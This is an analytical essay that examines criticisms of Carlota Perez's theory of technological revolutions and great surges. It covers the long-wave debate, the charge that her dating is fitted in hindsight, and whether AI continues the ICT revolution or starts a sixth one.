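# Criticisms of Carlota Perez's theory of technological surges as applied to AI

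## Perez's theory and where it places AI

Carlota Perez is a British-Venezuelan economist who studies how new technologies spread through an economy, and how investors and governments speed or stall them. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she argued that capitalism has passed through five technological revolutions since 1771. Each began with a few decades of increasingly speculative investment that ended in a crash, and broader prosperity came only after governments had reformed their institutions. The book found a following among investors and technology executives, and in 2025 and 2026 commentators routinely cited it when arguing over whether artificial intelligence is a bubble. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), an essay for Project Syndicate, Perez argued that AI is part of the fifth revolution rather than the start of a sixth. She dates the fifth,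 in information and communications technology (ICT), from Intel's microprocessor of 1971.

Perez calls herself a neo-Schumpeterian. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, held that innovation drives growth, that entrepreneurs need bankers willing to back them, and that new industries rise by destroying old ones, which he called creative destruction. The neo-Schumpeterians kept the claim about innovation and worked out what he had left undeveloped, especially how firms develop technologies and how one innovation leads to the next. Chris Freeman of the University of Sussex, whom Perez later married, did much of this work. He and Perez also made the state and politics part of the explanation. Schumpeter, as Perez (2015) recounts in *From long waves to great surges*, thought governments should stay out of the economy except in extraordinary depressions. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*,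 an interview with the development economist Amir Lebdioui (2025), she said that Keynes saw the role of the state but missed technology, while Schumpeter saw technology but missed the role of the state.

### What counts as a revolution

A technological revolution, in Perez's sense, is a cluster of interrelated technologies, industries and infrastructure that transforms the whole economy. She gave Lebdioui three tests for one. The cluster has to raise productivity and cut costs across the economy. Its skills have to reinforce one another, as they do in electronics, computing and software. It also has to include new infrastructure that opens up markets, as canals once did and the internet does now. Most revolutions also have a cheap input that producers and consumers come to use as heavily as they can: coal in the second, steel in the third, oil in the fourth and microelectronics in the fifth.

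Perez very much wants green technology to succeed, but it doesn't pass her tests for a revolution, because an expert in solar panels doesn't necessarily know anything about wind turbines.

Each technological revolution brings new machines and what Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm, the shared best practice for organising production that firms in every industry eventually copy. Her term "great surge of development" refers to the decades-long spread of one revolution and its paradigm through the economy and society.

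### How a surge runs

Perez divides a surge into an installation period and a deployment period, with a turning point between them. The fourth surge, mass production, shows these stages most clearly.

A surge begins with *irruption*, as the industries of the previous surge mature, which they tend to do at about the same time. Their productivity gains shrink, their markets fill up and their profits come under pressure, so investors run out of good opportunities in them and start backing radically new industries. Then comes a "big bang", an innovation impressive enough to show everyone what might be done and earned. For mass production this was Ford's Model T in 1908. Surges overlap, in this case by more than a decade. When the Model T appeared, Europe was still enjoying the Belle Époque, the golden age of steel and heavy engineering.

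*Frenzy* follows as financial capital takes over. Perez uses this term for the money of investors who seek quick gains and can move on at will, as opposed to production capital, the earnings that established businesses reinvest in their products and markets. Speculative money is useful at this stage because it pays for experiments with unpredictable results. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), a post for her project The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions, Perez explained that the new industries are too small to absorb all the money investors want to put into them, and over-investment ends in a bubble. Share prices drift away from what the firms are worth. She calls such a system "structurally unstable" in a passage of the 2002 book reproduced by the business newsletter Stratechery. In the American 1920s the money went into cars, housing, radio, aviation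 and electricity.

The *crash* came in 1929 and opened the turning point. A recession brings financiers back to reality, but Perez argues that its length depends on governments, whose rules and institutions still suit the previous revolution. By her count, turning-point recessions have lasted from two to thirteen years, and the American one after 1929 was the longest. Meanwhile, the people whose skills and regions lost out grow angry. She told Lebdioui that the supporters of populists are "not the poor but the impoverished", and leaders can use their resentment, as Hitler did, or answer it with reforms, as Franklin Roosevelt did.

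*Synergy*, the first phase of deployment, starts when the reforms take hold. Mass production depends on having enough buyers. After the Second World War, strong unions and the welfare state gave workers steady incomes to spend, and home ownership in the new suburbs increased demand for refrigerators and cars. Cold War procurement added to demand. In Perez's phrase, government "tilts the playing field" by making the investments that benefit society the profitable ones, and production capital takes the lead from finance. The result was the post-war boom, which she dates from 1950 to 1973.

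Perez began her research during a period of *maturity*. In the mid-1970s she belonged to a research team in Venezuela that was studying why the price of oil had jumped from about $2 a barrel to $7.50. She went through the main technologies developed since the car and found that practically everything ran on oil or electricity or was made of petrochemicals, so the whole system had depended on cheap oil. When she asked what engineers would turn to next, she noticed the falling cost of microelectronics, which led her to the idea of successive revolutions.

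The turning point is the least automatic of these steps. Investors will chase profits without encouragement, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that governments will reform. Perez herself treats a golden age as a possibility that politicians can fail to bring about.

### The five surges

The table follows Perez's article of 2015.

| Surge | Big bang | Core country | Bubble | Recession | Golden age |
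|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's mill, 1771 | Britain | Canal mania | 1793–97 | Great British leap |
| 2. Steam and railways | *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | Britain | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| 3. Steel and heavy engineering | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant, 1875 | Britain, USA, Germany | London-funded building in Argentina, Australia and the USA | 1890–95 | Belle Époque; Progressive Era |
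| 4. Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | USA | Roaring Twenties | 1929–33 (Europe); 1929–43 (USA) | Post-war golden age |
| 5. ICT | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | USA | Internet mania; then global finance and housing | 2000–03; 2008–? | "Global sustainable 'golden age'?" |

Perez calls the dating "inevitably fuzzy". She no longer uses the older term "Kondratiev long waves" because she tracks the spread of technologies rather than rises and falls in output.

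Perez herself put the question mark in the last row. The fifth surge has had two large crashes and no golden age. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who met Perez when she lectured at IBM in 2005, has asked her from time to time when deployment would begin, and she has always answered that the financial correction it requires has not yet happened. She told Lebdioui that the response to the crashes of 2000 and 2008 was to blame, because the authorities supplied "free money to continue the casino" instead of punishing the culprits. A 2022 post on the same delay, as summarised in the list of *Articles and Blogs* on her website, names China and the decoupling of global finance as the main reasons. Wladawsky-Berger also quotes a reason she gave in 2017, that people live longer and so the older generation has been slow to hand power to younger "digital natives".

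Each of these explanations may be true, but the theory needs a lot of them to account for the fifth surge, and her verdict about AI depends on that surge.

### Why AI is not a sixth revolution

Perez expects AI to create new technology platforms and to transform or eliminate many industries. But she argues that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution", and the 2024 essay uses this distinction to place AI within the ICT revolution.

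Perez defines a technological revolution as a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations" and argues that no single technology, however powerful, can lift an economy for decades. AI, in her account, depends on the internet, which in turn depends on powerful microprocessors and computers, and all of these belong to one long transformation, the mechanising of mental rather than manual work. She therefore treats AI as a continuation of the ICT revolution. The first stage of that revolution was microprocessors, computers and software, and the second was the internet and the globalisation that came with it. AI may turn out to be the third, together with robotics and networked devices.

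The premise about dependence is weaker than it looks, because every revolution on Perez's list depended on the ones before it. The third used steam engines in its ships and transcontinental trains, and microprocessors need electricity, yet she does not classify computing as part of the age of mass production. So the argument has to rest on the other premise, that AI does the same kind of job as the rest of computing, and on the test of shared skills. AI passes that test easily, since people who know chips, software and networks can apply that knowledge to AI. Someone who wants to call AI a sixth revolution would have to show that it does a different kind of job, or that a new cluster of industries, inputs and infrastructure is forming around it.

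In *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* (2021), Perez wrote that technological revolutions form only once the previous one is exhausted. In the 2024 essay, she describes ICT as "still in the middle of its diffusion process". If both statements hold, a sixth revolution cannot have begun yet, however capable AI is.

Perez supports the argument with three historical parallels and considers plastics the closest match for AI. In the 1930s, midway through the mass-production revolution, industry began to make polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber. Like AI, these materials had almost unlimited uses. They spread from textiles to construction, made many human skills redundant and ruined several countries that had depended on exporting natural materials. Although they were revolutionary, they were still one part of the age of oil and cars.

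Electricity is the harder case, because most people see it as a revolution in its own right. It replaced the belts that had carried power through factories from a central steam engine, lit theatres and streets, and ran the trams that let cities spread. Perez answers that none of this could have happened without cheap steel, which electrical equipment and long-distance cables required. In her account, electrical engineering was from the 1890s one branch of the steel and heavy-engineering revolution, alongside chemical, civil and naval engineering.

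Her third parallel is Bessemer steel, which arrived in the 1860s, midway through the age of iron and railways. It replaced brittle, rust-prone iron and allowed engines to become much faster and more powerful. At first it only improved the existing system. Later processes, such as the open-hearth furnace, made steel cheap enough to become the central material of the next revolution.

The parallels point to different futures for AI. Petrochemicals became part of the revolution already under way, while steel and, according to Perez, electricity were forerunners of the next one. She writes that AI will certainly become part of the digital revolution and could also prepare the ground for a sixth revolution, perhaps one that combines AI with biotechnology and new materials. This concession is larger than it seems, because an observer in the 1860s who classed Bessemer steel as a railway technology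 would have been right by Perez's scheme but would have missed what mattered most about it within fifteen years.

### What the placement means for policy

Perez says the question matters more than it may seem, because her advice to governments depends on the answer. In her account, nobody knows in the early decades of a revolution which uses of the new technology will work, and the state leaves financial markets to pay for experiments. Even then, she told Lebdioui, the state should protect people who lose their jobs and skills. By the middle of a surge, the technology's potential and the social damage are clear, and it is time for new institutions and regulation. If AI belongs to a revolution that is more than fifty years old, the period of open experiment should be over.

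Perez therefore wants governments to do mostly the same things with AI as with ICT as a whole. In her 2024 essay, she proposes subsidies that steer technology in a greener direction and regulation of platforms for harms already known. Her larger aim is to reconnect finance with the real economy, since she thinks capital markets increasingly work like "a global casino". She says little about AI models as such. Readers who believe that AI poses new dangers of its own will find her programme incomplete, because she treats AI as the latest product of a system whose faults she had identified long before.

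### The crash she expects

Perez told a Financial Times columnist in August 2025, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." She added that the end of the AI bubble could set off "gigantic instability", because global debt exceeded three times GDP and capital markets had turned to speculative games such as crypto. Another article from that month, excerpted on her website, quotes her as saying that today's experience is "no different" from the crashes of earlier cycles. By October she was telling Lebdioui that a financial crisis was "in the making" and putting world debt at almost four times GDP. Her website lists no interviews or podcasts from 2026, and its press entries for that year are by other people, some of whom apply her framework to AI.

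Her warning came before the market turned. In early November 2026, Paul Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts* reported that shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27 percent from their peak and that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had risen sharply. Past booms support her warning of a crash. Nathan Warren and William Gildea's *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (2026) found that three in four technology booms that needed a physical build-out ended in a bust. It also found that the booms that went bust had built ahead of paying customers, whereas it estimated that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

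However, an AI crash would not show that Perez has placed AI correctly. On her reading, it would be the third crash of the ICT surge, and perhaps the one that finally forces reform. Someone who thinks AI began a sixth revolution could see the same crash as the end of that revolution's first frenzy.

Perez's critics raise three main objections. Many economists doubt that long waves exist in the data, and if they don't, a theory that grew out of them would lack statistical support. Others say her dates are so loose that she could have fitted them to the pattern in hindsight. And some hold that AI is spreading too fast, or has too many uses, to follow a course she worked out from canals, railways and cars.

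## Whether long waves exist, and whether Perez needs them

Perez built her theory from an older one, which holds that capitalist economies speed up and slow down in cycles of about fifty years. Mainstream economists have mostly treated those cycles as a curiosity, but her theory may not depend on them.

### The original claim

In 1925 the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev published a study of long series of prices, interest rates, wages, trade, output and consumption. The data came from France, Britain and, to a lesser extent, the United States, according to Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological innovation and long waves* (1994). Kondratiev concluded that the data suggested cycles averaging fifty years since the end of the eighteenth century. He placed the peaks around 1810–17, 1870–75 and 1914–20, dates that Joshua Goldstein lists among dozens of others in *The Long Wave Debate 3*. Trotsky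 and others attacked the theory because it implied that capitalism recovers from each slump. Stalin's government imprisoned Kondratiev in 1930 and killed him in 1938. Gerald Silverberg reports in *Long Waves* (2003) that scholars now blame this less on his wave theory than on his support for agriculture and markets in Soviet planning.

Kondratiev thought inventions, wars, gold discoveries and investment in infrastructure belonged to one feedback process. Schumpeter attributed long waves to innovation. In *Business Cycles* (1939), he named the waves after Kondratiev and dated the first, the Industrial Revolution, from 1787 to 1842, the second, the railway wave, from 1843 to 1897, and the start of a third to 1898. He placed shorter cycles of investment and inventories inside each wave.

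Schumpeter wrote that nothing in his model required a constant period, and that each cycle's length depended on the innovations driving it. Silverberg admires this caution but complains that it leaves unclear what evidence could have counted against Schumpeter. Schumpeter still used his three-cycle scheme throughout the book.

### What the sceptics asked for

Simon Kuznets, whose national income figures Schumpeter had used, reviewed the book in 1940. He agreed that innovation was important and that individual industries start slowly, expand fast and level off. But he thought Schumpeter had failed to prove that fifty-year cycles exist or that great innovations cluster in time, according to *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022), a survey of rival chronologies. Kuznets also reasoned that if innovations arrive at random and spread at very different speeds, their effects on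 the economy should blur together rather than form a wave.

Rosenberg was also sceptical. Rosenberg and Frischtak (1983), in *Long Waves and Economic Growth*, accepted that growth varies a great deal over the long run, but asked whether this variation was more than a sum of random events. They then set four conditions for anyone who traces long waves to technology. Albuquerque (2017), in *Nathan Rosenberg*, quotes them at length.

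Innovation has to cause the swings, which means that changes in the rate of innovation must govern investment, and clusters of innovations must move total output or employment. A computer simulation by Silverberg and Lehnert suggests how this could work. In their simulated economy, innovation had practically no correlation with productivity growth in the same years, but it was a very good predictor of productivity growth twenty to thirty years later, because an innovation has little effect until it has begun to spread. This makes the causal claim plausible, but a simulation cannot show that real economies behave this way.

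Long waves also require regular timing. New inventions are usually primitive, people's expectations affect how fast they adopt them, and many inventions are of little use without complementary products or infrastructure. It would be surprising if all this took about the same time in every century. Yet some research on diffusion supports the long-wave side here, since transport and energy systems have often taken about fifty years to spread and have followed one another at similar intervals. Other technologies spread faster and less regularly. Silverberg says it is "still a mystery" why infrastructure should keep to fifty years.

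The effects must also reach well beyond the new industries, through their suppliers and the firms that use their products. Rosenberg and Frischtak thought machine tools, chemicals and electrical equipment had spread improvements in this way, but they considered the step from there to long cycles an "untested hypothesis" at most. Alessandro Nuvolari wrote in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* (2019) that it was still untested thirty-six years later. He found that Freeman and Francisco Louçã, whose 2001 history of the five revolutions is the fullest account in this tradition, had suggested many such links but never systematically measured them.

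Rosenberg and Frischtak's remaining condition was that a theorist has to show that the sequence repeats, because one boom after one great invention is not a cycle. They knew of no model that satisfied all four conditions, and they left the historical question open until somebody produced one.

### Three cycles in 150 years

Statistical records are too short to settle whether long waves recur. Economic historians have reconstructed national output back to the late eighteenth century at best, and a 150-year series has room for only three fifty-year cycles.

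Long waves are also hard to detect because output rose so much over the nineteenth century that any wave is small by comparison. A researcher has to remove the growth trend before looking for a wave. Kondratiev fitted a trend and studied the deviations from it. The economist Edwin Frickey objected in 1942 that the result depends on the choice of trend. With a flexible enough formula, a researcher can produce almost any long cycle.

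Smoothing can also create cycles. Long-wave researchers often remove ordinary business cycles by replacing each year's figure with an average over, say, nine years. Neighbouring averages share eight of those years, so even if the yearly figures are random, each average has a correlation of 8/9 with the next. One unusually high year raises nine averages in a row, and the graph rises and falls in waves. Statisticians call this the Slutsky effect, after Eugen Slutsky. Repeated averaging can generate cycles of any length.

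Something similar may happen in the economy itself. In Silverberg and Lehnert's simulation, innovations arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and investment flows towards the more profitable ones. This produced marked fluctuations of forty to sixty years, with no fixed rhythm. Such long swings would be real and have technological causes, but nobody could use them to predict when the next one would come.

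Spectral analysis, the standard tool for finding cycles, measures how much of a series' variation occurs at each cycle length. A true fifty-year wave should appear as a peak at fifty years. In 1966 the econometrician Clive Granger found that variation in economic series typically rises smoothly with cycle length, without distinct peaks. Silverberg suspects that researchers see fifty-year waves because that is about the longest cycle their data can show, and that they would see longer waves in longer records.

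Believers in long waves largely agree on the dates, but this is weaker evidence for the waves than it seems. Joshua Goldstein compared the chronologies of thirty-three scholars from every school of the debate and found that, with one or two exceptions, they matched closely. But many of these scholars worked from price histories, and people can agree on when prices turned without having shown that the turns form a cycle. The agreement also breaks down after 1945. Walt Rostow, who relied on prices, has a downswing from 1951 to 1972, while Ernest Mandel, who relied on output, has an upswing from the 1940s to 1968. Rostow's downswing covers almost exactly the years that Perez calls the post-war golden age.

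Better methods have not ended the dispute. In 1999 J. P. Goldstein, a different Goldstein, fitted trends together with cycles of three lengths to data from several countries. He concluded that long waves exist and that countries go through them at the same time. Estimating trend and cycle together is better than choosing a trend beforehand. But if the countries all rise and fall together, a dozen of them observed over three waves provide little more evidence than three observations.

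The best opposing test looks at innovations instead of output. Silverberg and Bart Verspagen (2003) combined several lists of basic innovations and counted each innovation once, at its earliest date. Allowing for a changing trend, they compared the yearly totals with a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently and the variance of the count equals its mean. The variance was too high for independent arrivals, so innovations do cluster. However, the clusters were not regularly spaced, and one cluster did not make another more likely. Both results could be right, since output might move in waves for reasons unrelated to the timing of inventions. The lists rest mostly on experts' opinions of which innovations were basic, which is a weakness whatever the result.

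### Why Perez gave up the waves

Perez started inside this tradition, and her 1988 article with Freeman kept the long waves but added long overlaps between them. The 1920s bothered her. Kondratiev's third wave peaks by 1920, which puts the decade in a downswing, yet America was booming, and most of the technologies behind the post-war boom were developing and starting to spread. Perez writes that Freeman was uneasy too, and that his book with Louçã all but redefined the downswing as a period of adjustment to new technologies.

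Perez set GDP aside and studied how technologies spread. Each set of technologies follows an S-shaped curve, spreading slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it matures. In the fast middle stretch, she repeatedly found a bubble, crash and recession that split the process in two. Because that sequence did not fit fifty-year swings in growth rates, she dropped the term "long wave" and wrote of "great surges of development" instead.

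The 1920s alone would not have forced her to do this. J. J. van Duijn, using world industrial output, put the peak of the third wave in 1929, which keeps the decade in an upswing. But in his chronology the 1920s boom comes late in an old wave, and Perez wants it to come early in a new revolution.

The change lets her avoid several problems. She doesn't need surges to have a fixed length, and says herself that they have lasted from under forty years to over sixty. She also doesn't have to remove a trend from GDP or find a peak in a spectrum. Others in the field would accept the same change. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* argues that scholars would be better off accepting that technology develops unevenly, even if that meant giving up the idea of long waves.

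Some of Rosenberg and Frischtak's conditions still apply, though. Perez says that each revolution brings a leap in productivity and can lift the whole economy. Both are claims about output, so she still has to show that technology caused these effects and that they spread as far as she says.

She also acknowledges a drawback of her approach. Long waves, she writes, "can be the object of statistical testing", whereas great surges "are a historical narrative". Her method is what Freeman and Louçã called reasoned history, which explains growth through qualitative accounts of technologies, institutions and politics as well as through statistics. Silverberg thinks nobody in this field should give up on statistical tests. He considers doing so either a retreat into metaphysics or a return to the kind of economic history that Rostow and others already practised, which he regards as legitimate but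 less ambitious.

Perez has some justification. Schumpeter himself called total output "a figment", and aggregate figures can hide the rise of a new industry behind the decline of an old one. The historical data from studies of technological revolutions is also so scant and disputed that Perez and Murray Leach gave up their hope of pooling it. But they also hold that periodisations are theoretical frameworks, which nobody can judge correct or incorrect. That goes too far, because people can measure diffusion. If Perez says that a technology spread through the economy in a particular surge, figures on its spread can support or contradict her.

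### A century of steam

Nuvolari has such figures, and his objection applies to surges as well as waves. He argues that the technological systems behind the supposed waves last a very long time, in some cases more than a hundred years, and so are hard to match to a sequence of fifty-year episodes. His main example is steam. He estimated steam engines' share of Britain's capital stock in mining and manufacturing. The last column of the table adds Perez's dates.

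| Year | Steam's share of capital | Position in Perez's chronology |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 1.2% | Before the first surge |
| 1800 | 3.4% | Deployment of the first surge |
| 1830 | 7.2% | A year after the second surge began |
| 1870 | 9.8% | Deployment of the second surge |
| 1907 | 12.3% | A year before the fourth surge began |

Steam's spread through industry does not fit inside the surge that Perez named after it, whether measured by share or in absolute terms. Her age of steam and railways begins in 1829, by which time steam had already reached more than half the share it would have in 1907. The share rose by about 1.3 percentage points a decade between 1800 and 1830, and by only about half that in each of the later periods. Absolute growth came late, with steam horsepower in British industry rising from 1.4 million in 1870 to 9.1 million in 1907, although these figures exaggerate the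 increase because the earlier one counts power in use and the later one counts capacity.

Even "steam" is too simple a label. Newcomen and Watt built low-pressure engines, and from the early nineteenth century engineers developed high-pressure ones, which needed a different body of knowledge. Mines, factories and ships adopted these at different times because each had its own engineering problems. Steam was also slow to spread beyond a few industries. Mining, textiles and metal manufacture had 88 percent of industrial steam power in 1870 and still had 71 percent in 1907.

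Perez has an answer to part of this. Her second revolution was a cluster that included the railways, and Nuvolari's breakdown by industry doesn't list them. A technology's influence on how people do business may also peak long before its share of the capital stock does. She accepts long overlaps between surges, and Freeman and Louçã allowed that a revolution might take more than a century to spread, with its greatest influence somewhere in the middle. But the more overlap she allows, the less useful the boundaries between surges are for working out what a given technology is doing at a given date.

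Nuvolari would keep much of the neo-Schumpeterian account, including the idea that technologies matter as interlocking systems. He borrows the term "development block" from the Swedish economist Erik Dahmén for a set of activities that complement and stimulate one another. Machinery, machine tools, steam engines, coal and iron formed one such block, and semiconductors, computers, software and networking equipment form another. He fits the blocks into the traditional scheme of three industrial revolutions, which roughly merges Perez's first surge with her second and her third with her fourth. He does not expect growth to follow technology on any schedule, so his scheme predicts less than hers, which counts in its favour given the steam figures.

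### Where this leaves AI

The doubts about Kondratiev's waves do little to weaken Perez's placement of AI, which rests on how technologies fit together and not on a cycle in GDP. Nuvolari even supports that placement. In 2016 Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum popularised the idea of a fourth industrial revolution, a label others have applied to AI and robotics. Nuvolari answered that every technology Schwab listed was a recent or possible future development of ICT. But he wrote before large language models came into wide use, so he was judging much weaker systems.

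Her phases are a poorer guide to timing. Steam was still growing in importance in British industry seventy-eight years after the *Rocket*. If ICT lasts as long after Intel's microprocessor, it will still be growing in importance in 2049, and an investor will not be able to tell from the phase of the surge whether AI's best decade is the 2020s or the 2040s.

The steam figures also weaken Perez's case against a sixth revolution. She holds that a new revolution forms only once the previous one is exhausted, and that ICT is still in the middle of its diffusion. But British industry added most of its steam power after 1870, when the age of steel was beginning. Perez can reply that exhaustion means shrinking profits and productivity gains, and that an exhausted technology may keep spreading for decades. But then ICT could be exhausted even though it is still spreading, and a sixth revolution could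 already have begun.

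## Whether the dates are fitted in hindsight

Perez dates each surge from an event whose importance became clear only later. Nobody in 1971 could have known how far the microprocessor would spread. Stratechery, technology analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter, pointed out in 2021 that the Macintosh was still thirteen years away in 1971 and the web browser twenty-two. Historians can hardly avoid working in hindsight, but it exposes Perez to the charge that she picked her dates to suit the pattern. Critics who make this charge may mean that the dates are loose enough to fit almost any history, that five cases are too few to establish a pattern, or that no event could prove her wrong. These objections need separate answers, because a scheme with loose dates can still contain testable claims.

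### What the dates allow

The dates in this table come from Perez's article of 2015. The subtractions are not hers.

| Surge | Big bang | End of turning point | Years from big bang to end of turning point | Years to next big bang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1771 | 1797 | 26 | 58 |
| 2 | 1829 | 1850 | 21 | 46 |
| 3 | 1875 | 1895 | 20 | 33 |
| 4 | 1908 | 1933 (Europe); 1943 (USA) | 25; 35 | 63 |
| 5 | 1971 | Still to come, in her view | 55 so far | ? |

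If the next gap falls within the range of the past ones, a sixth big bang could come at any time from 2004 to 2034. The average gap is exactly fifty years, which would put it in 2021, a year before generative AI reached the public. That near-match is mostly luck, since an average of four gaps that differ by up to thirty years is a poor basis for prediction. Still, Perez's dates allow for AI as a sixth revolution, so her argument that it isn't one has to depend on the nature of the technology.

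The time from big bang to the end of the turning point was steadier in earlier surges, at 20 to 35 years, but the fifth surge is far outside that range. By Perez's count, no earlier turning-point recession lasted more than thirteen years, whereas the current turning point began with the crash of 2000 and has lasted twenty-six.

Perez's chronology looked much tidier in 2002, when her book treated the dotcom crash as the fifth surge's turning point. If the recession of 2000–03 had completed that turning point, the surge would have reached the end of it in 32 years, within the usual range, and a golden age could then have followed. Perez did not see one, and she later added the recession of 2008 to the turning point. This change ruined the neat chronology, so it is hard to accuse her of adjusting dates to preserve it. She did keep the order of events, in which a crash is followed by reform and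 then a golden age.

The 2008 crash also fits poorly with a computing revolution. The dotcom crash hit the new industry itself. According to *Bubbles and Crashes*, an index of four hundred dotcom stocks rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80 percent in nine months, and the bubble barely extended beyond dotcom and closely related sectors. The bubble that burst in 2008 was in housing and finance, as Perez acknowledges in her own label for it. If a housing crash can count as the ICT surge's crash, the link between a technology and its crash is looser than the canal and railway manias suggest.

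Perez also doesn't treat every crash as a turning point. In *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) interviewed the investor Paul Kedrosky, who listed American railway crashes in 1873, 1878 and 1887. Perez counts none of these as a turning point and places the railway age's turning point in 1848–50, because she follows the country where each revolution begins, which for railways was Britain. She also acknowledges several collapses during the third surge, mostly in what she calls "the peripheral world". But this means that a crash counts as a turning point partly because a golden age followed it, which people living through the crash cannot yet know.

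### Where her readers think we are

People who accept Perez's model disagree about which phase they are living in, though they ought to be able to agree roughly. Roehner (2003), reviewing her book for the economic history site EH.NET, wrote that the world was already in synergy. Because chip prices were falling faster than ever, he did not take the slowdown of the time as a sign that the revolution was ending. Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that the two decades after the dotcom crash had been the golden age and that the ICT revolution had now reached maturity. He pointed out that over four billion people were online and that established companies such as Apple and Microsoft had given investors some of the best returns, as Perez expects when production capital dominates.

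In 2019 Perez rejected the idea that the turning point was over, writing on Twitter, "I see the present as the 1930s." The media entrepreneur John Battelle came round to a similar view in *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025). He had presumed for about ten years that the internet was well into deployment, but now thought AI might mark the turning point. *The AI Bubble Question*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, includes a scenario in which AI has begun a sixth wave and is in its installation period.

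These datings place the present in almost every phase, but they conflict less than they seem to. If synergy began around 2003 and maturity had arrived by 2021, a new installation period would follow in the 2020s, so Roehner, Ben Thompson and the sixth-wave scenario can all be right. The main dispute is whether the years after 2003 were a golden age.

A golden age has to make more people better off, but Perez allows the beneficiaries to change. In her account, the Victorian boom raised the industrial, commercial and professional elites, and only the post-war boom turned the workers of rich countries into middle-income consumers. The years after 2003 look much better by the Victorian standard than by the post-war one. Synergy doesn't have to be benign either. In her 2002 book, Perez wrote that the German war economy after 1933 could be seen as "a synergy phase of a sort", and Ben Thompson suggests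 that China may have entered synergy, with mass surveillance and censorship as part of it.

Perez reasonably denies that a period with a world financial crisis and widespread populist anger was a golden age. But her dating of the present depends on that judgement, and measuring how far ICT has spread can't settle it. According to Ben Thompson, she also suggested that Covid-19 might end the long turning point, as the Second World War had ended the previous one in America, but in 2025 she was still waiting for the crash.

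### Five cases and two hundred

Roehner liked the book and praised Perez for following one mechanism through several historical episodes, while most economic historians study one country in one period. But five revolutions are a small sample, and he warned that firm conclusions would be "very hazardous" if the mechanism were defined by more than five parameters.

The reasoning comes from curve fitting. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, so it can fit any two points, and the fit proves nothing. A curve with five adjustable numbers can likewise fit any five points. Perez's model isn't an equation, so nobody can count its parameters exactly. The features she finds in every surge, such as a bubble, are not adjustable, since each is a claim that could have failed. But she lets six others vary: how long a surge lasts, how many crashes it has, how far the bubble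 spreads, how long the recession lasts, who gains from the golden age, and whether the golden age comes at all.

Perez checked her pattern. When she noticed something that might recur, she looked for it at the same stage of each surge, and she called these checks "genuine experiments in regularity" in a passage that Roehner quotes. The checks could have failed, since she might have found no mania over canals. But she already knew the history of every surge when she settled on the pattern. Only events since 2002 can test it on fresh evidence, and the result is mixed. In the middle of the dotcom slump she argued that the internet's wide diffusion still lay ahead, and she was right. By her own account, the golden age that was supposed to come with it has not arrived.

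Roehner suggested collecting more data and many more cases. He guessed that the sample would grow greatly if researchers included revolutions within single industries, such as those brought about by nylon, plastics and jetliners. William Gildea has since done something close to this for the boom-and-bust part of the theory. The three-in-four bust rate that Warren and Gildea report comes from his study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, in which he found some 200 booms that needed a physical build-out. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. A smaller study, which *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites, found that 37 of 51 innovations (73 percent) from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries had led to bubbles. The two samples probably share many cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

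Gildea's figure covers only booms that needed substantial construction, so it gives no failure rate for other booms or for technologies that spread without one. Warren and Gildea give no threshold for what counts as a boom or a bust. This matters because booms that end in a crash are easier to remember, and a period of heavy investment that ended quietly may never have been recorded as a boom.

Even so, 200 cases are much better evidence than five, and they support Perez's claim that investors in new technology tend to overbuild. But Gildea's busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, and neither was a technological revolution in Perez's sense. A bust alone therefore does not show that a revolution has reached its midpoint. The study also does not test whether golden ages follow busts, which is the more distinctive half of her theory.

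Kedrosky made a stronger claim when he told Derek Thompson that if the AI build-out did not end in crashes, it would be the first time in modern economic history. The quarter of booms that escaped a bust, about fifty of them, count against this. He may have meant only the very largest build-outs, since he ranks AI among the top five or so, but that would again reduce the sample to about five.

### The best case for a sixth revolution

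A case for AI as the sixth revolution can start from Perez's description of maturity. In her 2002 book, she wrote that in this phase new products run through their life cycles quickly, and large firms merge and pile up money they cannot invest profitably. Ben Thompson thought this described 2021 very well. TikTok had reached a billion users in three years, and the big technology companies were accumulating profits with no obvious way to invest them. He considered crypto the most likely next revolution, but AI is a far stronger candidate.

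On this view, the idle profits went into generative AI once it appeared. Derek Thompson cites a forecast that private spending on AI will exceed $700 billion in 2026. As a share of GDP, that is more than the combined peak annual spending on key public works of the 1930s, the Manhattan Project, the electricity boom of the 1940s, the Apollo programme and the interstate highways. Creative Strategies describes a possible new cluster of language models, software agents and computing on graphics processors, with data centres and power generation as the infrastructure.

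The AI cluster is not yet separate enough from ICT to meet Perez's definition. The data centres are new in scale, but customers reach them through the internet, whereas canals and railways were themselves new routes to market. The cheap input is still microelectronics. A defender could answer that the new input is model output, which firms buy in bulk and use in their own work, and this may become the better description if prices keep falling. Who is building the data centres also favours Perez. Her revolutions begin with financiers backing newcomers, but much of the AI build-out comes from the richest companies of the ICT age. Outside money, much of it debt, is paying for part of it.

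Perez did not fit AI into her scheme in hindsight. In a 2019 Twitter post, more than three years before ChatGPT, she listed it with robots, 3D printing and blockchain among the technologies of the present surge. She also placed it there when Wladawsky-Berger asked her directly, some time before her 2024 essay. The early date is also a drawback, because she classified AI before anyone had seen what it would become and has kept the classification since.

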